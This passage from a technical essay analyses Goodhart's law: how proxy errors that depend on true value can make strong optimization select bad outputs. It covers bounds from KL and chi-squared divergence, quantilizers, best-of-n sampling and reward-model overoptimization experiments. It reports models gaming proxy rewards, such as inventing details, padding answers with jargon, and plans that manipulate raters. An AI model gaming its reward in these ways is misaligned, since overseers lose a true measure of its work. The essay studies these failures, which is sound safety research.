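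How far true value falls depends on how steeply the errors grow near the bottom. In the model above, they grow without limit as true value approaches zero. A gentler version is the value-scaled error σ(V)ε from the previous section, with σ(v) = e^(−v), an exponential true value of mean 1 and a power-law ε with index 2. The limit is

E[V e^(−2V)] / E[e^(−2V)] = (1/9) / (1/3) = 1/3.

Worthless outputs now get errors only e times as large as those of outputs worth 1, so they pass about 7.4 times as often, and two thirds of the baseline is lost. For a general tail index α, the limit is 1/(1 + α), compared with 1 + α when the errors are proportional to true value. A lighter tail makes the result worse here too, and in this case it does so at any fixed selection strength as well as in the limit, because when the tail is lighter, a small difference in error size has a larger effect on which outputs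 pass.

### Why errors might gather on poor work

Raters can sometimes verify good work, but they have to rely on judgment for bad work. If a mathematical argument is correct, someone may be able to turn it into a formal proof that a computer can check. Failure to do this proves little, because correct arguments can also be hard to formalize. Raters then have to read the argument and decide how convincing it seems.

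Suppose 20% of the arguments are correct and worth 10, and 80% are wrong and worth 0. Raters verify every correct argument and score it exactly 10. They judge the wrong ones by reading them, with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. About 2.3% of the wrong arguments look impressive enough to score above 10. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling.

| Number of arguments to choose from | Average true value of the winner |
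|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 |

Choosing from ten arguments works well because they usually include a correct one and rarely include a wrong one that scores higher. With a hundred, some wrong argument will probably score above 10, and the result is worse than picking at random. If the raters made the same normally distributed errors on correct arguments, choosing from more arguments would never reduce the average true value, because normal errors are log-concave.

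Kwa and Thomas suggested that dependence might help when really good plans are easy to check, and the same example can support their suggestion. If the raters rank every verified argument above every unverified one, the winner is correct whenever a correct argument is available. Correct arguments then score too high, if anything, and the errors rise with true value. The damage in the table happens because the raters use verification only to remove their own errors, and then let an unverified argument outrank a verified one.

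Optimization can also reach outputs that the raters could never judge well. A reader of the post argued that people usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and that in other circumstances it can be unrelated to true value or even opposed to it. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains far more imitation faces than real ones. An expert can usually judge a proposal for AI alignment, but perhaps not one written with a superhuman ability to manipulate the expert. The reader didn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

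Manipulation may be more common in bad plans because their writers have more reason to use it. A writer has less need of tricks when the plan is good, and more to hide when it is harmful. Kwa's view, described earlier, that a trick for getting high ratings has little effect on true value is reasonable if the trick could be attached to any plan. But if writers choose their tricks for these reasons, the largest errors will occur mostly on bad plans, even though the tricks don't make the plans worse.

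Competition for resources could have the same effect. Another reader pointed to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world where everything people value draws on one limited budget. An optimizer told about only some of those things sacrifices the others. Similarly, a writer with a fixed number of hours must divide them between making a plan work and making it look convincing. If an hour of polish adds more to the score than an hour of real work, the highest-scoring plans will tend to contain the least real work. The reader objected that the model rules out improvements that use no resources or that also help with something else, which often happen in reality. In the earlier example, the same effort improves both a plan and its appearance, and the error rises with true value instead.

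These arguments concern what is plausible and include no measurements of where any actual rater's errors fall. Kwa and colleagues also think that dependence is a problem in reward models. They suggest that training for high error may bring out features that people actively dislike, and they call for research into why outputs with large errors are bad. As a possible remedy, they propose reward models whose errors point in directions orthogonal to human preferences. That isn't enough if "orthogonal" means only uncorrelated, because in Kwa and Thomas's exercise the error averages zero at every true value and selection still leads to the worst possible plans. The designers would also have to make sure that large errors are no more common on bad outputs than on good ones.

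## Whether the independent case is a bound

Independence is not a bound in general, because pairing the same true values with the same errors in a different way can make selection go either better or worse. Suppose true value is exponential with mean 1, the error has a power-law tail with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and someone approves every plan that scores 100 or more. The table shows three ways of pairing true values with errors.

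| Pairing | Share selected | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Better plans get larger errors | 0.012% | 10.0 |
| Errors fall on plans at random | 0.010% | 1.02 |
| Better plans get smaller errors | 0.010% | 0.00005 |

When better plans get larger errors, a plan that a fraction s of plans beat is worth ln(1/s) and has an error of 1/√s. Its value and error add up to 100 when s is about 0.00012, so the best 0.012% of plans pass. When better plans get smaller errors, the worst 0.01% pass instead.

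These pairings are close to the extremes. Every plan with an error of at least 100 passes, whatever its value, so at least one plan in 10,000 passes under any pairing. The best one in 10,000 plans average 10.2 in value and the worst one in 10,000 average 0.00005, so no pairing can give a result outside that range. As the threshold rises, the top row grows without limit, the middle row tends to the baseline of 1, and the bottom row tends to 0.

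Knowing whether error mostly rises or mostly falls with true value isn't enough to tell whether the plans that pass are better or worse on average than under independence. Suppose a random tenth of the plans follow the first pairing and the other nine tenths follow the last. Better plans then strongly tend to get smaller errors across the whole population. But the average true value of the plans that pass is 1.19, higher than under independence, because the few excellent plans that get through outweigh the many worthless ones.

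### Room above and room below

Whether the independence assumption can be too optimistic or too pessimistic in the limit depends on what the theorem for independent error predicts. Theorem 6, which covers light-tailed error, predicts that average true value climbs to its maximum. Average true value can't exceed that maximum under any dependence structure, so the independent limit is either right or too optimistic. It was too optimistic in the earlier normal example with a covariance of −1.5, where average true value fell without bound.

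Theorem 5 predicts that the average true value returns to the baseline when error is independent and heavy-tailed. Dependent error can leave the average above or below the baseline. With value-scaled error, a population with a baseline of 0 ended at −8, and its mirror image ended at +8. But if error and true value are positively associated, selection can't take the average below the baseline. The independent limit is then the worst possible case, so assuming independence can only be pessimistic.

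With exponential error, the independent average levels off between the baseline and the maximum, so it can also be too high or too low. This remains true under positive association, which only rules out results below the baseline.

This asymmetry applies in the limit of strong selection. At finite selection strength, assuming independence can be pessimistic even when Theorem 6 applies. When true value had variance 4 and error had variance 1, the average true value of the top 1% by proxy score was 4.8 under independence and 5.0 with a covariance of 1. Both averages tend to infinity as selection gets stronger, so a theorem about the limit can't be used to distinguish them.

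### Bounds from the selection strength

If we keep a fraction q of the plans, their average true value lies between the average for the worst fraction q and the average for the best fraction q. This holds for any error, however the error depends on true value. If true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the plans with the top 1% of scores have an average true value between −2.67 and 2.67.

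With normal error of variance 4, selection can pick either the best or the worst 1% of plans. It picks the best if X = 2V, because the score is then 3V, and the worst if X = −2V, because the score is then −V. If the error is independent with the same variance, the selected plans have an average V of 1.19. Assuming independence can therefore be too optimistic by up to 3.86, but too pessimistic by at most 1.47.

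The same reasoning limits best-of-n sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when true value is normally distributed, no rule for choosing among N draws can beat the expected maximum of N normal variables on average. For 100 draws, the best possible average is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and by symmetry the worst is 2.51 below it. Choosing by a proxy with independent normal error of variance 4 gives an average of 1.12 above the mean.

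If we know only the standard deviation of true value and not the shape of its distribution, the selected average has a wider possible range. It can be at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the baseline, which is 9.95 for the top 1%. It reaches that limit only if all of the selected 1% have the same extreme true value and all of the other 99% share a different one.

These ranges widen as selection gets stronger, and in the limit they allow anything from the minimum true value to the maximum. Knowing how large the errors can be gives a better bound. Let T be the selected plans and B the group of the same size with the highest true values. No group of that size has a higher average score than T, so the average score of T is at least that of B. Writing each score as true value plus error and rearranging gives

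average V in T ≥ average V in B − (average X in T − average X in B).

The difference in brackets is at most the average error of the fraction q of plans with the highest errors, minus the average error of the fraction q with the lowest. If every error is between −0.5 and 0.5, selecting by the proxy therefore loses at most 1 point compared with choosing the best plans directly.

Suppose instead that true value and error are each normal, with standard deviations of 1 and s, but depend on each other in any way. If the best fraction q of plans has an average value of m, then

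average V in T ≥ m · (1 − 2s).

With s = 0.25, the top 1% of scores has an average true value of at least 1.33. As selection gets stronger, m grows without limit, so average true value does too whenever s is below one half. Theorem 6's prediction then holds however the error depends on true value. For larger errors this argument gives no such guarantee, and at s = 2 selection picks the worst plans if X = −2V.

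### When the KL divergence is small

Kwa and Thomas wanted to drop the independence assumption in their later work on the KL penalty. Theorems 1 to 3 in their paper with Garriga-Alonso don't assume independence, because they describe what an optimizer could do at a given divergence rather than what the plans above a threshold are like.

Theorem 1 is about any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It shows that another distribution can have a mean as high as one likes while the KL divergence between them is as small as one likes. To construct it, Kwa and colleagues make values above some large t more likely, until their total probability is c/t. Such values average more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The cost in divergence is about

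(c/t) · log(c / (t · P(X > t))),

which shrinks to zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail the logarithm of P(X > t) grows more slowly than t.

If the probability that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for large x, an optimizer could raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Those scores average 1,500, so the overall average rises by about 15 points, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 would also add about 15 points, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

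Theorem 3 extends this to language models. A model writes text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Therefore, for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. That includes a distribution where the text is almost always ordinary but very occasionally has an enormous score.

Theorem 2 states that if the true value V is light-tailed, a bounded divergence keeps the average of V bounded, and this average returns to its original level as the divergence shrinks to zero. A policy can then have a huge average score while its average true value barely differs from the original. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can change its average by at most σ√(2K). At 0.0003 nats, that is about 0.02 standard deviations.

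However, Kwa and colleagues define light and heavy tails by large positive values only, so V can be light-tailed and still take enormous negative values fairly often. In that case, the theorem's conclusion holds for gains but not for losses. Applying Theorem 1 to −V shows that if very harmful outputs have a heavy tail, a policy can do arbitrarily large average harm with almost no divergence. For example, suppose an output that does y points of harm is overrated by 2y, so it scores y, and y has the tail 1/y³. The optimizer that gains 15 points of score with a divergence of 0.0003 nats then loses 15 points of true value.

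A small KL divergence limits losses as well as gains only if the lower tail of V is also light. In Corollary 1, Kwa and colleagues claim only that true value approaches a level "no higher than the base policy", which requires only a light upper tail. Elsewhere, they write that the policy's true value is about equal to the original model's, but guaranteeing this requires both tails to be light.

When both tails are light and the divergence K is small, dependence hardly matters. If V is normal, no dependence structure can move the average true value more than σ√(2K) from the baseline, so the independent prediction can be wrong by at most twice that. At K = 10 nats, the average true value can move at most about 4.5 standard deviations in either direction, which still allows substantial harm.

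The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which could let true value grow too.

### Correlation and the chi-squared divergence

People who use a proxy usually have some evidence that it tracks true value on ordinary outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turned this evidence into a guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. One of their examples is a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, which correlates with short commutes when everyone drives normally. When the cars optimize average speed, they block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

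Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They measure how far the optimized policy moves from the base policy with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average factor by which outcomes have become likelier, minus 1. The KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of that factor. Keeping only the top 1% of outputs makes each of those 100 times likelier, so χ² is 99.

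Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. Here σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of true value and score under the base policy, and "gain" means the optimized policy's average minus the base policy's:

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof measures V and U in units of their standard deviations and uses the difference U − rV, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in score beyond that must come from true value. The proof doesn't use independence, and its only condition on the tails is that the variances are finite.

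If the score is normal, the top 1% of scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The bound is positive only if 2.67 exceeds √(99(1 − r²)), which requires a correlation r of at least 0.963. The required correlation rises with selection strength, from 0.81 for the top 10% to 0.994 for the top 0.1%.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. Writing g for the gain in score in standard deviations, their bound is

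(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

It becomes positive at the same correlation as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but it is less negative below that point and slightly higher above it. The table compares the two bounds for the top 1% of a normal score. Its second column gives the result when true value is also normal and the error is independent. All values are in standard deviations of true value.

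| Correlation of score with true value | Independent normal error | Lower bound, Laidlaw and colleagues | Lower bound, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.19 | −13.9 | −7.4 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 0.97 | 2.59 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 2.64 | 1.27 | 1.29 |

A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to the earlier case of independent error with four times the variance of true value. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound of −13.9 is of no use there, because the selection strength alone guarantees at least −9.95. Even at a correlation of 0.90, the selected plans may be much worse than average. In the worst case, true value follows the score closely over the bottom 99% of plans and collapses in the top 1%, which contains too few plans to lower the correlation much.

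Information about the errors can support a stronger guarantee than a high correlation alone. If the error is uncorrelated with true value and its standard deviation is a quarter as large, the correlation between score and true value is 0.97, but the correlation bound guarantees a gain of only 0.25. If true value and error are also each normally distributed, the earlier bound guarantees a gain of 1.33, because normality rules out rare, enormous errors.

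Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence because, unlike the KL divergence, it becomes very large when a policy makes a rare output much more common. In the example with a 1/x³ tail, aiming for scores above a million instead of above 1,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

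The bound can't always guarantee an improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy can bring the bound above zero. In these cases, some of the variation in reward comes from situations the policy can't choose between. The designer can still use the bound to decide when to stop, since a policy whose bound is at least zero can't be worse than the base policy.

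### Quantilizers

Some guarantees hold without any correlation. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limited optimizer called a quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. She was worried about systems that maximize an incomplete measure, such as one that earns money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an optimizer that ranks actions from a base distribution by the stated measure and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is fixed in advance.

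A quantilizer that selects from the top fraction q of plans makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, so it can't increase expected harm by more than a factor of 1/q. If the proxy's error is independent, selection can't make the worst plans more common at all. Without independence, if one plan in a thousand does serious damage, up to one in ten of the plans in the top 1% could do so. Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk of a very harmful plan by a factor of up to 100, and by more with stronger selection.

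The guarantee on average true value is strongest when the measure only ever errs by overrating. *when to use quantilization* describes this as utility with a hidden part that is never positive, and reports that quantilizers then give the best available lower bound. The reason is short. If X is never negative and averages E[X] over the base distribution, its average among the selected plans is at most E[X]/q, so

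average V ≥ average U − E[X]/q.

Keeping the top fraction q gives the highest average score of any method that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, so it also maximizes the right-hand side. If raters overrate plans by 0.01 points on average, the top 1% of plans are overrated by at most 1 point on average.

This needs E[X] to be small to begin with. *when to use quantilization* justifies a similar assumption for a system that learns from a human teacher's behaviour. A teacher may leave some possible failures out of the stated reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. The assumption is plausible if careful people produced the base distribution, but less plausible if the plans come from a system that nobody has checked.

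### Worst cases for best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, carried out a similar analysis for best-of-n sampling from a language model. They assume that true value lies between 0 and some maximum R, and that the root-mean-square error of the scores is ε over the model's ordinary outputs. The error may depend on true value in any way. They measure regret, which is how far the result falls short of a better policy that someone might have hoped to match. Up to constant factors, their Theorem 3.1 bounds it by

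R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

C measures how far the better policy is from the original model. For example, C is 100 if the better policy draws at random from the best 1% of outputs. A larger N makes the draws more likely to include a good output, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to include a badly overrated one, which increases the second term.

To see where √N · ε comes from, suppose raters overrate one output in N by √N · ε and score the rest accurately. The root-mean-square error is then exactly ε, and the N draws include at least one overrated output about 63% of the time. If ε is 0.01, the damaging pattern for 100 draws is one output in 100 overrated by 0.1, and for 10,000 draws it is one output in 10,000 overrated by 1.

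Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by choosing a suitable problem for each N, so their results don't show that any particular set of errors makes best-of-n keep getting worse as N grows. The loss can't exceed R, so the second term is uninformative once N is above (R/ε)². But someone who knows only ε can't rule out that a larger N will make things worse, because they can't tell which pattern of errors they have. With independent normal error of the same size, a larger N would never make things worse.

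Dependence also limits what any other method can achieve. Huang and colleagues show that when C is at least 16, every method has some problem on which its regret is at least √C · ε / 4. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.025. Best-of-n can't guarantee regret proportional to ε in general, even with the best choice of N, but their InferenceTimePessimism method can. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws increases.

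*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a related bound for training a model on an imperfect judge. The bound depends on how well people can correct the judge using labelled outputs, and on how well those cover the outputs that training might favour.

InferenceTimePessimism is interesting here because it approximately maximizes the average score minus a chi-squared penalty of strength β. The resulting weight on each output is a straight-line function of its score, cut off at zero. As long as no score is more than β below the average, the cut-off never applies and the weight is

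1 + (U − E[U])/β.

The change in average true value is the covariance between true value and this weight, so

gain in V = Cov(V, U)/β = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β.

This is exact for any dependence structure and any tails, provided the variances are finite. At a given β, independence is optimistic if the covariance between error and true value is negative, pessimistic if it is positive, and exactly right if it is zero. The rare pairings that ruin threshold selection matter only through their effect on this covariance, which can be estimated from ordinary outputs with known true values.

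But the gain is small. If the lowest score is 3 standard deviations below the mean, β must be at least 3 standard deviations of the score, so the gain is at most r/3 standard deviations of true value. With a correlation of 0.45, that limit is 0.15, compared with a gain of 1.19 from selecting the top 1% under independent normal error. A smaller β can give a larger gain, but the cut-off then applies, and the covariance alone no longer determines the result.

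### Can anything be predicted without independence?

In an online discussion of the KL results, a reader asked what happens to expected true value when true value and error are both heavy-tailed. One of the researchers replied that it could be anything, because limiting the KL divergence essentially doesn't restrict the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. Drawing a conclusion would require an assumption about how error and true value vary together, and a different model of selection. The researcher added that the assumption of independence is enough for a conclusion under threshold selection, but that it is "pretty unrealistic" and there is no obvious way to weaken it.

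The reader expected both tails to be extremely heavy and similar to each other. They concluded that without independence we can predict effectively nothing, so people can argue for almost any outcome of Goodhart's law in real life, including that it is catastrophic, that it doesn't matter, or even that optimizing the measure helps more than expected.

This conclusion is correct for the case the reader asked about, but too strong for others. In the reader's case, Theorem 1 applies to true value, to its negative and to the error, so a small KL divergence restricts none of them. But if true value has finite variance, selecting the top 1% can't move its average by more than 9.95 standard deviations, even if it is heavy-tailed. If true value and error are both normal and the error's standard deviation is less than half that of true value, the error can't stop selection from working. Positive association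 rules out any result below the baseline, whatever the tails.

Most of these bounds are too wide to determine whether a real measure will help or harm. For the top 1% of a normal score, correlation alone gives a guarantee only above 0.96, and few measures of anything complicated reach that level. The reader's pessimism is therefore close to right for someone who knows only that a measure works fairly well on ordinary outputs and then optimizes it hard.

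In their reply, the researcher also expected error to have the heavier tail, in which case expected true value depends mostly on how good the outputs with extremely large errors are. In the example at the start of this section, plans with errors of at least 100 have an average true value of 10.2, 1 or 0.00005, depending on the pairing, which almost exactly matches the average for the plans that pass. So when error has a much heavier tail than true value, one can predict the result of strong selection from the average true value of the most overrated outputs, without knowing the whole dependence structure. Independence assumes that this average equals the baseline. The researcher doubted that it would be good in practice. If an AI system produces some random outcome that people overrate by 10 trillion points, there is little reason to expect the outcome to be worth having.

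## Where real reward models fall

People who optimize a real measure usually can't see how its errors relate to true value. If they have a second measure that they trust more, though, they can record how average true value changes as they optimize harder. Two patterns in that record count against independence:

- The floor test. If the average falls below the baseline, error isn't independent of true value, whatever its tails.
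- The peak test. If the average rises and then falls, error can't be both independent and log-concave. Independent error with a heavy tail or a bump could still explain the fall, as long as the average stays above the baseline.

Both tests assume that the optimizer favours outputs only for their scores, as best-of-n does. Reinforcement learning also changes a model in ways unrelated to the score, and those changes may be why a run fails a test. The units of the score don't matter, because both results still hold if the score is any positive multiple of true value plus independent error. Passing both tests doesn't show that error is independent, since positively associated error never lowers the average below the baseline either.

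The phrase "reward hacking" covers failures of both tests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that describes a failure of the floor test. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if optimizing it leaves the true reward below the starting policy's. Other researchers use the phrase when true reward declines from a peak while the proxy keeps rising.

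### Gold scores in place of people

The standard experiment comes from Gao and colleagues. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

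If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under both methods, gold scores rose and then fell, so these reward models fail the peak test. Gao and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a special case, in which true value is normal and error is independent and either normal or confined to a very narrow range. In that case, the gold score has to keep rising with the proxy score, so they concluded that either the error had some other distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the decline. They favoured the second explanation and expected most of the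 decline to come from outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

The floor test is harder to apply. Gao and colleagues describe a fall from a peak, but their claim that the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit extrapolates from the fitted curves. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The best-of-n experiment stopped at about 10 nats, so its curve would reach zero within that range only if it peaked by about n = 32. Once the curves fall below zero, they predict harm that independent error can't produce, but a curve that fits well near its peak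 may not hold that far out.

The gold score can also be wrong. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, and its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which can also make real optimization go wrong.

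### How heavy are the tails?

Independent error with a heavy tail could cause a fall from a peak, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models. The models were Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

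The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the texts from Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the texts from Llama because nobody would start optimizing from random tokens.

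Sampling can miss rare outputs, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring ones directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding inputs that bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The best sequence they found had a reward of only 2.24, and Llama would produce it with probability about e^(−1,340). A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. That much divergence would be enough for best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million samples.

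*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments add heavy tails artificially.

These measurements could have missed rare, extreme scores. If one text in a million received an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such text about 98% of the time, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements also describe only the score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be light-tailed even when the true value and the error are both heavy-tailed, though they think this is unusual. The earlier example of capped ratings and unlimited damage shows how this can happen.

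### Dependence or heavy tails?

Because of these measurements, Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found. They give two alternative explanations in a footnote. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed error even though the open ones don't.

Gao and colleagues' proxy scores are evidence against the second alternative. They grew roughly in proportion to d, and slightly more slowly under best-of-n, as the highest of n normal draws does. From n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, d grows by a factor of 1.3. If the error had a tail of 1/x³, the highest score would have grown by a factor of about 3.9 over the same range, because it increases as the cube root of n. This check would miss a heavy tail that begins only beyond one output in 60,000, but such a tail couldn't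 have caused a decline that appeared earlier.

Independent error with a bump is harder to rule out. A large bump would make the proxy score jump once n was large enough for a sample to land on it. The averaged scores showed no such jump, but they could look smooth if the jumps came at different values of n for different questions. Dependence is still the most likely explanation for the best-of-n results, and this argument for it doesn't rely on measurements of other reward models.

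### Experiments since 2025

Recent experiments give different results on the two tests. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against proxy reward models and used the average score of two larger reward models, the gold score, to measure true value. They expressed both scores in standard deviations and called the difference between them, the proxy error, "rent". Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was error. The rest was a real gain in gold score, so the models passed the floor test. They nearly passed the peak test, because the gold score mostly levelled off and never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

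Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the model can drift. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can also stall near a bad output whose score is mediocre but above the current average, even though a better output scores higher. A plateau in such a run may therefore not be the limit that the theorems describe.

The errors clearly weren't independent, even though the overall curves look harmless. Wang and colleagues asked factual questions while suggesting a wrong answer. Responses that adopted it had about the same proxy scores as those that didn't, but their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Across these responses, error therefore falls by about one point for each additional point of true value. Selection should then neither help nor hurt, as in the normal case where a + c = 0. After training,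 the models were indeed about as likely to adopt a wrong suggestion as before.

When a proxy did favour a particular behaviour, the models learned it. The table shows how the models answered neutral factual questions before and after training, and how often they made up details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies.

| Model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details |
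|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on a Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on a Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on a Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on a Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that explained how to look an answer up, so models trained on it stopped answering. These models also made up far less information. If true value means answering factual questions correctly, all four trained models fail the floor test, even though their gold scores on ordinary prompts rose. The two results don't conflict, because the factual questions differ from the training prompts, but the results show that a measure can pass or fail depending on what counts as true value.

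In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline. They trained models to satisfy lists of criteria, with a cheap language model as the judge, and had a stronger model grade answers on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%, so both runs fail the peak test.

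Heavy-tailed error can't be the reason, because both judges' scores run from 0 to 100% and the error can't exceed 100 points. The maximum score also makes some dependence unavoidable, as it did with the capped ratings earlier.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear failure of the floor test in a model trained for legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell 43 percentage points over training. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. The proxy reward still rose, and the answers grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. During training, the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero and often dipped below it. If the error had been independent, their covariance would have equalled the variance of true reward and so stayed positive.

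The accuracy fell early, from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of 476, on a set of 84 questions. The logged KL divergence never exceeded 0.0073 nats. That figure can't be the divergence over whole answers, because moving average accuracy from 50% to 33% takes at least 0.057 nats. It may be an average per token. The result therefore isn't a case of large harm at almost no divergence, which the theory allows only when true value has a heavy lower tail. Reinforcement learning itself could have caused some of the drop in accuracy, though the growth in jargon suggests that the model was following the proxy.

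Aouad and colleagues' follow-up to Gao's experiment is more informative about the height of the peak than about either test. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question. As they raised the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly like √(log M). In their explanatory model, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so it is calibrated, and optimizing it harder can't lower true reward. The model therefore predicts a plateau once the information in the comparisons runs out, but doesn't explain a decline.

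More shapes are possible in theory. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which true reward improves steadily, rises and then falls, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. Independent error rules out the last two, since both drop below the baseline immediately.

### What strong optimization finds

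The experiments cover fairly small models and moderate optimization, so predictions beyond that range rest partly on argument. One argument, illustrated earlier by the smiling faces example, is that a proxy works in the circumstances people chose it for but may be unrelated to true value elsewhere.

To see what this predicts, suppose 999 plans in 1,000 are of familiar kinds. Their true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and raters make independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. One plan in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind, and its score is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, whatever its true value. The last two columns of the table give the average true value of the selected plans under different assumptions about how good the unfamiliar plans are on average.

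| Threshold | Share of plans selected | Unfamiliar plans among them | Unfamiliar plans average 0 | Unfamiliar plans average −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 3,800 | 35% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 44,000 | 99.8% | 0.0 | −2.0 |

On familiar plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.89, and selecting the top 4% works well. Selecting one plan in 44,000 yields almost only unfamiliar plans. True value falls from its peak in both columns, but it falls below the baseline only if the unfamiliar plans are bad. So the argument gives a good reason to expect a decline, but the size of the decline depends on what the unfamiliar plans are like.

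Kwa replied to a similar objection, that the proxy and the true value are separate functions that agree only by coincidence on familiar cases. He thought the agreement would come from real features of the data, because training fits the proxy to true value. The error term then naturally represents the things people value that the proxy misses and the tricks that raise the proxy without adding value. He agreed that independence was probably the weakest part of the model. He defended the equation U = V + X, which holds by definition, but gave no reason to think that tricks are as common on good outputs as on bad ones.

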